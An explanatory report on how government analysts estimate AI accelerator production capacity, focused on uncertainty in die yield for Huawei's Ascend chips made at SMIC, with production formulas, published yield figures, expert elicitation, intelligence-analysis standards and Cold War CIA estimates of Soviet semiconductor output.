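# Yield uncertainty in government estimates of AI chip production capacity

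## How a chip production estimate is built and where yield enters

AI chip production capacity is the number of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, that a company or country can make in a given period. Outsiders can rarely count the accelerators, so government analysts start with the size of the factories and calculate how many they could make. This calculation requires the yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Manufacturers usually keep the yield secret, and official estimates can differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce who oversees export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make just 200,000 of its Ascend accelerators that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Six months later US officials had reportedly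 concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" of a single model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, which cites Bloomberg.

Officials use such numbers to decide which chips, memory and manufacturing tools to keep from a rival, and how much public money to put into new factories at home. The "few million" estimate reportedly informed the December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator to China. The House Select Committee on China (2025) demanded the evidence for that decision. Washington has since tightened its chip policy, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes.

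### From wafer to accelerator

A chip factory, or "fab", builds many copies of one circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is 300 mm across in modern fabs. The fab then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Fabs state their capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers they begin processing each month.

Some dies on a wafer are defective. *Chip Manufacturing Process (Cont.)*, a set of course notes from the University of North Dakota, uses a simplified example of a wafer with 20 dies. Three fail the first test, so the die yield is 17 out of 20, or 85%. The manufacturer seals the 17 good dies into packages, the housings that connect silicon to a circuit board, and tests them again. One more fails, leaving 16 products to sell. The packaging yield, the share of assembled products that work, is 16 out of 17.

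Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the usual contents of an AI accelerator's package. One or more logic dies do the arithmetic, and beside them sits high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Both rest on an interposer, normally a plain piece of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries thousands of connections between logic and memory. A single logic die can't be much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each.

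People use "chip" for both the bare die and the finished package. If each accelerator contains two dies, anyone who mistakes a count of dies for a count of accelerators will estimate twice the actual output.

### The production formula

The whole calculation fits on one line:

$$\text{accelerators per year} = Y_{\text{pack}} \times \min\left(\frac{12 \cdot W \cdot a \cdot N \cdot Y_{\text{die}}}{k},\ \frac{M}{m}\right)$$

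- $W$ is the number of wafers the fab starts each month.
- $a$ is the allocation, the share of those wafers that goes to AI dies and not to phone processors or other products.
- $N$ is the number of complete dies that fit on a wafer.
- $Y_{\text{die}}$ is the die yield and $Y_{\text{pack}}$ the packaging yield.
- $k$ is the number of logic dies in each accelerator.
- $M$ is the year's supply of HBM stacks and $m$ the number of stacks in each accelerator.

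The "min" is the number of accelerators that can be made from the available logic dies or from the available memory, whichever is smaller. The input in shorter supply is the binding constraint and alone sets output. Packaging yield is outside the bracket because a failed assembly wastes both the logic dies and the memory.

To find $N$, analysts divide the area of the wafer by the area of the die and then subtract the partial dies around the rim. One common version appears in the appendix to *SIAM* (2021), a paper on a simulator for multi-die AI processors. For a wafer of diameter $d$ and a die of area $A$:

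$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

The subtracted term is the circumference of the wafer divided by the diagonal of a square die, roughly the number of dies that the edge cuts through. With a 300 mm wafer and a 665 mm² die, the sum is 106.3 − 25.8, or about 80 complete dies. (The shape of the die and the width of the saw lanes move the true count a little.)

The textbook supplement *Integrated Circuit Cost* leaves that correction out of its basic equation, but warns that the result is approximate. The omission makes little difference for small dies. *Flexible Phased Array Sheets* (2023), a cost study of radio antennas, applies the correction to a 13.61 mm² die, which lowers the count by under 4%. For a 665 mm² die, the correction lowers the count by 24%, so an analyst who left it out would overstate output by about a third before making any assumption about yield.

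A hypothetical fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month and gives a quarter of them to an accelerator like the 910C would use 10,000 wafers a month for that chip, or 120,000 a year. At 80 dies per wafer, that makes 9.6 million candidate dies. If 40% of them work, a figure chosen only for illustration, the fab has 3.84 million good dies, enough for 1.92 million two-die assemblies. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for the 910C, which would leave about 1.54 million finished accelerators.

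This result assumes that memory is plentiful. At eight stacks of HBM per accelerator, those 1.92 million assemblies would need about 15.4 million stacks, and Epoch AI and others consider memory the current limit on Huawei's production.

This simple arithmetic is a useful check on published claims. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, states that at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would produce millions of Ascend dies per month. But 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of 665 mm², even before any are lost to defects. The intended figure was probably millions per year, which fits the analysis's other statement that all of SMIC's advanced capacity could produce tens of millions a year.

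Dividing by $k$ also assumes that the manufacturer tests dies before packaging them and discards the bad ones. If it paired untested dies at random instead, both would work in only 16% of pairs (0.4 × 0.4), and the same wafers would produce about 610,000 accelerators rather than 1.54 million. Real tests are somewhat imperfect because some defective dies pass as good, an error that *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) includes in its model. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for multi-die products, multiplies wafer, die, packaging and test yields together for a conventional single-die chip but warns, partly for this reason, that simple multiplication fails for packages with several dies.

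Packaging yield is the product of the yields of several steps. The *Lifecycle* model multiplies the yield of bonding dies to the interposer by the yield of bonding the interposer to the base of the package. Very small failure rates add up when a die has many connections. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of processors that cover an entire wafer, cites research in which each electrical connection could bond successfully more than 99.99% of the time, but the bonding yield for a whole die was only 81.46% because each die had over 2,000 connections.

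### Defects and die area

The 40% above came from nowhere. To derive a die yield, engineers start from defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. If defects land at random and independently of one another, a die of area $A$ collects $A \times D$ of them on average, and the Poisson distribution (the standard rule for counts of rare, independent events) gives the chance that it collects none:

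$$Y_{\text{die}} = e^{-A D}$$

Designers give die area in square millimetres, but fabs usually give defect density per square centimetre, so unit errors are common. A 665 mm² die is 6.65 cm². For 40% of such dies to work, $D$ has to be about 0.138 defects per cm². *Wafer-scale Computing* gives 0.09 for the 7 nm process of TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, based in Taiwan, so the illustration assumes a fab with about 50% more defects per cm². The survey puts the yield of a 510 mm² die on TSMC's process at around 60%, and the formula gives 63% with $D$ at 0.09.

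Defects in real fabs tend to cluster, and several defects on the same die ruin only that die, so the exponential formula is somewhat pessimistic for large dies. *Chiplet Actuary* uses a common alternative, $(1 + AD/c)^{-c}$, in which a smaller $c$ means more clustering and a very large $c$ gives nearly the same result as the exponential. The equation in *Integrated Circuit Cost* is this formula with $c = 2$, and it is justified by years of observed factory yields. Designers can also add spare circuits so that a die with a defect still works, which is why the definition counts only defects that make a die fail.

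Fewer large dies fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*). Epoch AI reports that Huawei went from two 665 mm² dies in the 910C to two dies of about 400 mm² in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch thinks yield is the likely reason, because Huawei expected to depend far more on SMIC and less on dies from TSMC. If defect density is 0.138 for both sizes, the formulas give 80 candidates on a wafer of the larger dies, of which 32 work. A wafer of the smaller dies has 143 candidates, of which about 58%, or 82, work. Cutting die area by 40% therefore multiplies the number of good dies by about 2.6. Each accelerator contains less silicon, but the wafer produces around 55% more working silicon in total.

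A yield figure therefore means little without the die size. *Integrated Circuit Cost* reproduces a history of memory chips in which yield was 48% in both 1980 and 1992, but the die grew from 0.16 to 0.97 cm² over that period, so defect density must have fallen about sixfold. For the same reason, a good yield on a Huawei phone processor would be misleading if applied to an Ascend. Epoch AI calculates that if the 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone chip yields 70%, the same defect density implies a 12% yield for an 800 mm² die.

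Yield also affects the estimate by a less obvious route. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gives a relatively low share of its capacity to Ascend dies because yields on such large dies are poor and small phone processors make better business sense. Die yield and allocation are separate terms in the formula, but at least in this account a change in the first would shift the second as well. An analyst who raises yield and leaves allocation alone may understate the change in output. (A government that orders the fab to favour AI dies could break the link.)

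### Five things called "capacity"

After Kessler gave his 200,000 figure, a lawmaker asked what it covered, as Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. The question was fair because officials and analysts use "capacity" for at least five quantities. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, includes two of them. Huawei planned about 600,000 910C accelerators for 2026, and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. At an 80% packaging yield, 600,000 910Cs would require 1.5 million dies, so the two numbers may describe nearly the same plan.

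| Meaning | Unit | Worked case | A published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed wafer capacity | Wafer starts per month | 40,000, with 10,000 for AI dies | 45,000 at SMIC's advanced nodes by the end of 2025 (Patel and colleagues) |
| Good dies | Dies per year | 3.84 million | Up to 1.6 million planned by Huawei for 2026 (Gulf News) |
| Finished accelerators | Packaged units per year | 1.54 million | 600,000 910Cs planned for 2026 (Gulf News) |
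| Accelerators shipped | Units delivered per year | Depends on stocks | 805,000 Ascends in 2025 (Patel and colleagues) |
| Total computing power | H100-equivalents per year | Depends on the model | 880,000 from Huawei in 2026 (Epoch AI) |

Installed capacity is the most visible of these figures and the furthest removed from a count of finished accelerators. SMIC's 45,000 wafers per month is a year-end level, so multiplying it by twelve would overstate the total for 2025. Epoch AI also allows five months from wafer start to finished chip, so wafers started after July add nothing to that year's chip output.

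A shortage of other components can hold the number of finished accelerators below what the supply of good logic dies would allow. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, but estimated Huawei's total at 805,000 accelerators because there was too little HBM. Accelerator output can also exceed current die production when a company has a die bank, a stock of finished dies held for later packaging. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, which let it assemble accelerators that an estimate based on Chinese wafers would have missed.

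The table separates production from shipments, but some estimates mix the two. Patel and colleagues give Huawei's "production" for 2024 as 507,000 units "shipped", and Epoch AI compares the 800,000 Ascends that Huawei produced in 2025 with the 4.5 million accelerators that Nvidia sold. The difference between production and shipments may be small over a full year, but it is larger when a company is building up stock or when accelerators finished in December reach customers in January.

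Total computing power is the number of accelerators multiplied by the performance of each (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators, a 2022 model, that would provide the same computing power. Comparing computing power instead of units changes the result more than most disputes about yield would. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, or about one for every four. In H100-equivalents, that becomes 880,000 against 23 million, or one for every 26. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates that even 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, which it calls a very aggressive assumption, would provide only about 5% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power. H100-equivalents are based on the arithmetic speed in the specification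 sheet and don't account for memory or software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower than its H100-equivalents suggest, because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

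## Gathering yield evidence from open sources and intelligence agencies

SMIC does not publish its yields, and Huawei does not disclose how many of its Ascend dies work. No US agency has published the yield assumption behind its Huawei figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the June 2025 figure of 200,000 accelerators and that December's "few million" reflect different yields, different wafer counts or something else. Anyone estimating the yield of an Ascend die has to piece together a range from press reports, bank research and whatever an intelligence service can collect, and most of this evidence is weaker than it first looks.

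### Published figures for SMIC

Nearly all the open figures are for SMIC's "7 nm" manufacturing, which is a family of processes. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes the third generation, N+3, which SMIC now uses to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. The Ascend 910C uses the older N+2. A yield figure for "SMIC 7 nm" therefore leaves both the process and the die unclear.

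The lowest figure comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which in 2025 put SMIC's 7 nm yield at 20% for fully functional chips, according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Chips that aren't fully functional can sometimes still be sold. According to CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC’s in the USSR*, the Soviet chipmaker Angstrem sold 64-kilobit memory chips with faulty cells as 32- or 16-kilobit models, and Intel did much the same with one of its own chips. If Huawei can use Ascend dies with a few dead sections, its share of usable dies could be much higher than 20%.

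In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing industry sources, reported a yield twice as high, nearly 40%, for the 910C. The newspaper said this had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. Tsai and Li repeated the story in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, for the trade publication DIGITIMES.

Two banks' estimates fell in between. Morgan Stanley expected the yield of the Ascend 910B die to be 30% at the end of 2025 and 70% by 2027. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, took these numbers from a fragment of the bank's report posted on social media. Mizuho estimated SMIC's yield at about 30% in 2025, according to the technology news site Wccftech. A rumour put the yield of SMIC's newer 5 nm process at 60–70%, but Wccftech noted that a rival leaker's source in China said it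 was made up.

| Yield | Date | Chip or process | Stated basis | Original source | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2025 | SMIC 7 nm, fully functional chips, die not named | None given | CSIS | Zafar |
| Nearly 40% | February 2025 | Ascend 910C, N+2 | Unnamed industry sources | Financial Times | Tsai and Li |
| 60% | No deadline given | Ascend 910C, N+2 | Huawei's target | Financial Times | Tsai and Li |
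| 30% | End of 2025 | Ascend 910B die, 78 per wafer | Bank forecast, method not given | Morgan Stanley | Zafar, from a social media post |
| 70% | 2027 | Ascend dies | Same forecast | Morgan Stanley | Zafar, from the same post |
| About 30% | 2025 | SMIC, die not named | Bank estimate, method not given | Mizuho | Wccftech |
| 60–70% | Not given | SMIC 5 nm, die not named | Disputed rumour | An online tipster | Wccftech |

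These seven numbers come from far fewer sources. The 40% and the 60% come from one newspaper story, so they count once however many outlets repeat them, and the 60% is only a goal. Morgan Stanley's 30% and 70% belong to a single forecast. Excluding the rumour, the sources are CSIS, the Financial Times and two banks. The banks may not be independent of each other, since both gave 30% for the same year and neither gave a basis. It is safer to count them as one source until someone shows that they worked separately.

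Morgan Stanley's 30% looks like a modelling input. The bank counted 78 dies per wafer, close to the 80 that the formula gives for a 665 mm² die, and assumed a price of RMB50,000 for each 910B. Zafar gives the resulting revenue for 2025 as RMB58.5 million, which must be a slip for billion, since RMB58.5 million would buy only 1,170 chips. RMB58.5 billion would buy 1.17 million. At 78 dies per wafer and a 30% yield, making that many takes exactly 50,000 wafers. Such a round total suggests that someone at the bank picked a wafer count and a yield and multiplied them. (The bank also gave 7,000 wafers a month for 2025. Over a full year that would be 84,000, so it was presumably the rate at year-end.)

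CSIS's 20% and the Financial Times's 40% could both be right. They may describe different months, or one may count only perfect dies while the other counts all sellable dies. They may also describe different factories, since a yield for the 910C as a product could include the dies Huawei got from TSMC. Or the 40% might be the share of whole accelerators that work. CSIS's industry sources said roughly 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, so a 40% yield across both stages would mean a die yield of about 53% (0.40 ÷ 0.75).

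An output figure is evidence about yield only if its author didn't use a yield to calculate it. Zafar, for example, combines the 20% yield with SMIC's reported target of 50,000 wafers a month and gets 400,000 910Cs a month. Anyone who later worked backwards from the 400,000 would get a yield of 20% and might mistake it for independent confirmation.

Forecasters who keep their yield assumption private may still reveal something about it. Patel and colleagues do not openly publish theirs, but they call it conservative and set it below the yields of TSMC, Intel and Samsung. They also write that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, which they expect to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If they mean a million dies a year and the share is 9%, SMIC would use 64,800 wafers holding 5.2 million candidate dies, so at least 19% of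 those dies would have to work. With a 5% share, the minimum rises to 35%. These figures loosely constrain the yield Patel and colleagues assume, but do not measure the yield SMIC achieves.

The newest physical evidence, from June 2026, includes no yield figures. Ahmad and Wagner examined cross-sections of the SMIC-made Kirin 9030 and a phone chip from a comparable TSMC process. Export controls prevent SMIC from obtaining extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine features more directly, so it builds its tightest metal layer by quadruple patterning. This takes more steps than the double patterning they found in the TSMC chip, which leaves more room for misalignment. The fins in SMIC's transistors are also taller and thinner (about 9.5 times as high as they are wide, compared with 7.8 for TSMC), and making fins too tall and thin lowers yield.

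All of this makes a low yield plausible, but it doesn't provide a figure. A chip from a finished phone has already passed its tests, so a teardown can't show how many others failed. Teardowns are better at establishing the die's area and process, and estimating yield requires both. It may soon also matter which fab made the chip. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, and two fabs running the same process can have quite different yields.

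### From scattered figures to a range

For each yield figure, the estimator first records the die and its area, the process, the fab and the month. The estimator also notes whether the figure was a measurement, a forecast or a target, whether it counted dies at wafer test or finished accelerators, and whether dies with disabled sections passed. The estimator discards figures with no named die, which can't be converted to another die size, and figures with no date, which can't be matched to a stage in the fab's progress.

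Applied strictly, this rule excludes Mizuho's 30% and CSIS's 20% as well as the 5 nm rumour. Mizuho's figure is for the foundry, not a specific die. CSIS's figure isn't tied to a die either, at least as Zafar relays it, so it stays out until someone asks CSIS which chip its sources meant. That leaves only the Financial Times's 40% and Morgan Stanley's 30%, one of which is a forecast. The estimator then groups the remaining evidence by origin, so that ten articles about one leak don't outweigh a single independent report.

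Two numbers are too few for statistics, so the usual next step is expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability ranges from people who know the subject. The question has to be narrow enough that the answer could later be checked against a test record. An example is what share of the complete 665 mm² Ascend dies that SMIC finished on N+2 in the last quarter of 2025 passed the test for use in an accelerator.

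Each expert answers alone, before any discussion, because groups drift towards the view of whoever speaks first or has the highest rank. The interviewer asks for a low and a high value before the central one, since people who begin with a best guess tend to set the extremes too close to it. The interviewer also needs to define "low" and "high", and one common choice is a 5% chance that the true yield is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high value. If the expert is well calibrated, these ranges contain the true yield nine times in ten.

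Suppose that three experts give the following answers, which are invented for illustration.

| Expert | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former 7 nm process engineer | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Equipment supplier | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Bank analyst | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 20% | 33% | 50% |

Averaging the experts' answers gives a range of 20–50%, while taking the outermost answers gives 15–60%. Averaging is reasonable if the experts drew on separate knowledge. If all three had read the same newspaper story, their agreement partly reflects that story, and the wider range is safer. The interviewer should therefore ask each expert for reasons as well as numbers, and check those reasons against the list of origins. Some interviewers also test experts on questions with known answers, such as the yields of older processes, and give more weight to those who score well.

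A second round can help if the experts see one another's reasons and then revise their answers in private. The first-round answers are worth keeping for comparison. If the range narrows sharply without new evidence, the experts have probably just deferred to one another.

### What intelligence agencies can add

An insider at the fab is the most direct source. A process engineer may know each product's yield week by week, which satellite images and customs records can't show. But the number that reaches an agency may be management's target, the yield of the best batch, or an exaggerated figure given to a customer. Insiders can also have reasons to understate yield, for instance if a manager wants money for new tools. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) described Soviet enterprises that met their quotas through creative accounting and outright falsification. A spy who copied such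 a plant's official reports would have obtained false numbers even though the documents were authentic. The agency therefore needs to know who measured the yield, on which wafers, and for what audience.

Intercepted communications can avoid part of this problem, because two engineers trying to fix a process have little reason to mislead each other. A message from the fab to its customer might even include a test report. But intercepts are often fragmentary. A message that gives "38%" may refer to one batch, one test or one area of the wafer, and may identify the product only by a code name that nobody outside the company can decipher. A company that suspects it is being monitored can also plant false figures.

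Procurement records are better evidence of wafer capacity than of yield. According to CSIS's industry sources, SMIC got etching, deposition and inspection tools through two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun. Inspection tools help a fab find defects, so their purchase is a reason to expect better yield later, but it doesn't show that yield has risen.

Analysts can sometimes estimate yield by comparing purchases. Suppose that records show 10,000 wafers a month going to Ascends, enough for 800,000 candidate dies, while Huawei buys bases for 120,000 packages a month. At two dies each, those packages would use 240,000 good dies, which suggests a yield of 30%. The same records would fit a yield of 60% if Huawei had left half of the good dies unpackaged while it waited for memory.

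The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes a case in which equipment was a poor guide to output. A Japanese firm built a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, a pre-chip technology that stored data on magnetically coated wires, and handed it over in December 1976. The contract set a capacity of 120 million bits a year, but the plant made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its rated output for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to low-quality Soviet base metals, not to the Japanese machinery. An analyst who estimated output from a perfect inventory of the machines would have overestimated it more than twentyfold.

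Satellite images provide even less direct evidence of yield. They show new buildings, power lines, cooling equipment and delivery traffic, which can help analysts estimate when a fab opened and how large it could be. They cannot show defects on a wafer, so a fab with a 20% yield looks the same as one with a 60% yield.

### Stating the judgement under Directive 203

US intelligence agencies share a standard for writing up judgements, Intelligence Community Directive 203. Its text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. Analysts have to express likelihood in words from a fixed scale:

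| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts' confidence in a judgement depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it, and is separate from the likelihood of the event. Analysts are not allowed to state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

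Analysts also have to describe their sources, including the age of the information, the source's access and motives, and the chance of deception. They separate what they learned from what they assumed. If an assumption holds up the argument or fills an important gap, they state it and explain what would change if it proved wrong. Applied to the invented elicitation above, the result might read:

SMIC's yield on the 665 mm² Ascend die was likely between 20% and 50% in the last quarter of 2025. Confidence in this judgement is low because the open evidence consists mainly of one press report from unnamed industry sources and one bank forecast with no stated method. Three experts widened the range, but they may have relied on the same press report. This judgement also depends on the press report's figure covering only dies made at SMIC. If the figure includes dies from TSMC, SMIC's own yield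 is likely in the lower half of the range. Test records from SMIC would change this assessment.

The experts' averaged range was meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, which would permit "very likely". The sample uses "likely" instead because experts' ranges are usually too narrow and these experts may share a source. It doesn't use "probably", which also means 55–80% but belongs to a second set of terms, because the directive discourages mixing the two sets.

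"Low confidence" is harder to interpret. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, criticised the system; the government released the paper in 2024. The directive required confidence levels without defining them, so agencies developed their own criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of sources, but only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. The paper also argues that likelihood and confidence aren't fully separable, and that it would be nonsense, for example, to forecast with low confidence that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow.

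That objection has some force for a yield range, because weak evidence has already made the range wide and a "low confidence" label could count the same doubt twice. But readers can also learn from the label that one good document could move the whole range, which the range alone doesn't show. The label would matter more under proposals to tie export thresholds to a confidence-graded assessment.

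For yield, giving a margin of error may work better than using a word like "moderate", because anyone calculating output can multiply by a low, central and high figure. US analysts used confidence to convey the margin of error on estimated numbers in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Intelligence University. A 1953 paper on Soviet production statistics recommended restating each estimate to show the confidence in that figure. In January 1976, according to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for its judgements in two major product lines. It paired them with letters for the analyst's confidence in the source material, but later dropped the experiment.

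The directive also requires analysts to consider alternative explanations and to state when a judgement differs from earlier published analysis. A reader who had seen both the 200,000 and the "few million" figures would want that information. But the directive applies to intelligence agencies, not to the Commerce Department's export-control officials, such as Kessler. Those officials can give Congress a number without a confidence level, a description of sources or a stated yield.

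### The CIA's estimates of Soviet chips

American analysts have faced this problem before. The CIA's *Production of Semiconductor Devices in the USSR* (1959) estimated that the Soviet Union made about 24.5 million germanium and silicon devices in 1958, compared with 132 million in the United States. The report noted that Soviet plants inevitably produced many devices of medium or poor quality, but its main comparison was in units produced.

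By the 1970s, analysts openly acknowledged that they lacked yield data. The CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974), a memo for the Commerce Department's export administration office, estimated that the Soviet Union made 45 million monolithic integrated circuits (complete circuits on one piece of semiconductor) and 40 million hybrid ones (which combined separate parts) in 1972. The analysts got these totals by adding up estimates for individual plants, but warned that information on each plant's yield was "practically non-existent" and that usable output was almost impossible to estimate.

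The CIA tried to work around its lack of yield data by looking at demand. Soviet civilian users would have needed at most eight million circuits in 1972, about 10% of the estimated output, and military demand was probably small because some fairly new military equipment still contained transistors and even vacuum tubes. The CIA concluded that usable output was probably only a fraction of the total. It also had a report that Soviet workers had to strip three computers on the production line for parts to get one that worked. East German equipment for aligning masks, the stencils used to print circuits, was reportedly a main cause of low yields there.

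This check was sensible, but it couldn't produce a yield because the missing circuits might have been scrap, warehouse stock or parts of weapons that the CIA didn't know about. The memo's output figures for discrete devices such as diodes also left out rejects by customers, which the analysts believed were substantial. Poor testing at the factory would make the plant's yield look better, because customers would find the failures instead.

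In 1985 the CIA compared Soviet microprocessor production with the West's. Companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, according to a US market research firm. The CIA suspected, based on "fragmentary information", that Soviet production was two to three orders of magnitude lower, or between 60,000 and 600,000.

The analysts also noted that the Soviets made an unusually large number of bit-slice processors, which split the work of one complex chip among several simple ones. The CIA attributed this to weak manufacturing, since a complete processor on one chip is harder to make. Epoch AI draws much the same inference from the smaller dies in the Ascend 950. In both cases, the design is evidence of a low yield but doesn't show how low it is.

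The 1985 assessment also suggested why low yields might persist. US manufacturers credited much of their high yield to large production volumes, which quickly revealed the steps that ruined the most chips. Engineers at a fab that makes few chips take longer to find those steps. If the same is true at SMIC, a large increase in Ascend production would itself raise the yield, and an estimate based on last year's yield would be too low.

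Two years later the CIA wrote that Soviet yields and quality remained far below Western levels. It cited an estimate that the industry could produce more than ten times as much in its existing floor space with US processes and equipment. That multiple reflects faster wafer processing as well as higher yields. The analysts reported that the Soviets were working hard to raise low yields on 64-kilobit memory chips and had begun "initial series production" of a 256-kilobit chip. The sanitised copy the CIA released gives no evidence for either statement.

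Later information about the 256-kilobit chip allows a rough check of the CIA's assessments. According to CPU Shack, Angstrem began work on the chip at Zelenograd, near Moscow, in 1985. From 1986 to 1988 the plant made very few, with a "depressingly low" yield, and marked them all as part of an experimental batch. So the CIA was right that Soviet memory yields were poor, but "initial series production" overstated what this plant was doing in 1987. The 1985 assessment came closer, forecasting that such chips would not enter production until the late 1980s.

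This account covers one plant and comes from a chip collectors' website, whose author drew on Russian computer-history sites. It can't be used to check the CIA's national totals or its estimate of microprocessor output, and another Soviet plant may have done better with the same chip. But it shows that a first production date reveals little about yield. Angstrem was only about a year behind Intel with its 4- and 16-kilobit memory chips in the 1970s, and a decade later its staff could make a 256-kilobit chip, but not many of them. The CIA also noted that the Soviets put new chips into weapons while the chips were still in prototype production, so finding one in a missile did not prove that the Soviets had a working production line for it.

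Around the autumn of 1988, the Soviets decided to make the 256-kilobit chip with dies from East Germany. From then on, dividing the number of finished chips with the Soviet part number by the number of Zelenograd's wafers would have overestimated the plant's yield. Dividing the number of Ascend chips from 2024 or 2025 by the number of SMIC's wafers would also overestimate yield, because TSMC made some of the dies.

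## Turning a doubtful yield into a range of output

Output is proportional to die yield, so uncertainty about the yield creates the same proportional uncertainty about the number of accelerators. The hypothetical fab that gives 10,000 wafers a month to a two-die accelerator like the 910C produces 9.6 million candidate dies a year. If 20% of them work, the fab has 1.92 million good dies, enough for 0.96 million accelerators before assembly losses. If 50% work, it has enough for 2.4 million. A packaging yield of 80% lowers the range to 0.77–1.92 million accelerators, but the top is still 2.5 times the bottom because the same packaging loss applies to both ends.

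The range is wide because outsiders don't know the fab's average yield, and they don't become any more certain of it as the fab makes more wafers. Hardly any of the range comes from chance. If analysts knew that each die had exactly a 32% chance of working and that defects fell independently, the year's total would be about 3.07 million good dies, give or take three thousand.

This calculation is reliable only if the yield evidence is for the die in question. Analysts often have a yield figure for a phone chip but need one for an accelerator.

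### Carrying a yield from one die to another

Under the exponential formula, a die's yield depends only on its area and the defect density. If two dies share a defect density, the density cancels out and leaves a direct conversion:

$$Y_2 = Y_1^{A_2/A_1}$$

This is how Epoch AI gets from an assumed 70% yield on the 137 mm² Kirin phone chip to 12% on an 800 mm² accelerator die, which has 5.84 times the area. An analyst might easily assume anything from 60% to 80% for the phone chip, which would put the accelerator's yield anywhere from about 5% to about 27%, a fivefold range.

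This happens because the large die covers the area of 5.84 phone chips, and all of that area must be free of defects. The optimist's yield for one phone-sized area is about 1.33 times the pessimist's (80 ÷ 60), and raising that ratio to the power of 5.84 gives about 5.4. A small die is therefore a poor guide to defect density. Phone-chip yields of 80% and 60% look fairly close, but they imply 0.16 and 0.37 defects per cm², a difference that affects the large die's yield much more.

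The actual 910C die is somewhat smaller, at 665 mm². The same three phone-chip yields give it 8%, 18% and 34%.

Fabs can use the tile idea to measure the effect directly. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014), a set of course notes on chip manufacturing, describes a "windowing" technique. An engineer takes a map of working and failed dies on a wafer, groups neighbouring dies in twos, threes and so on, and counts the groups in which every die works. Six Kirin dies cover 822 mm², so an intelligence agency that obtained such a map could count the fully working groups of six and get a fair idea of the yield on a very large die. The map would be much more useful to the agency than the phone chip's average yield.

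Converting from a large die to a small one reduces the relative uncertainty in yield. Yields of 20% and 50% on a 665 mm² die imply about 38% and 66% on a 400 mm² die, the approximate size of those in the Ascend 950. The high figure falls from 2.5 times the low one to 1.7 times. Huawei's switch to smaller dies therefore makes its output easier to estimate in percentage terms.

The range is wider when counted in accelerators. With 143 candidates per wafer, the same 10,000 wafers a month would supply 3.3 to 5.7 million two-die assemblies. The gap is 2.4 million, compared with 1.4 million for the larger die.

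Both conversions work only if the two dies have the same defect density, which in practice means they must be made on the same process, at the same fab, at about the same time. The Ascend 950 does not meet this condition, because Epoch AI places it on SMIC's N+3 process and the evidence for the 910C comes from N+2. If N+3 had 50% more defects per cm², the 38% and 66% would become 23% and 54%, and nearly all the narrowing would disappear.

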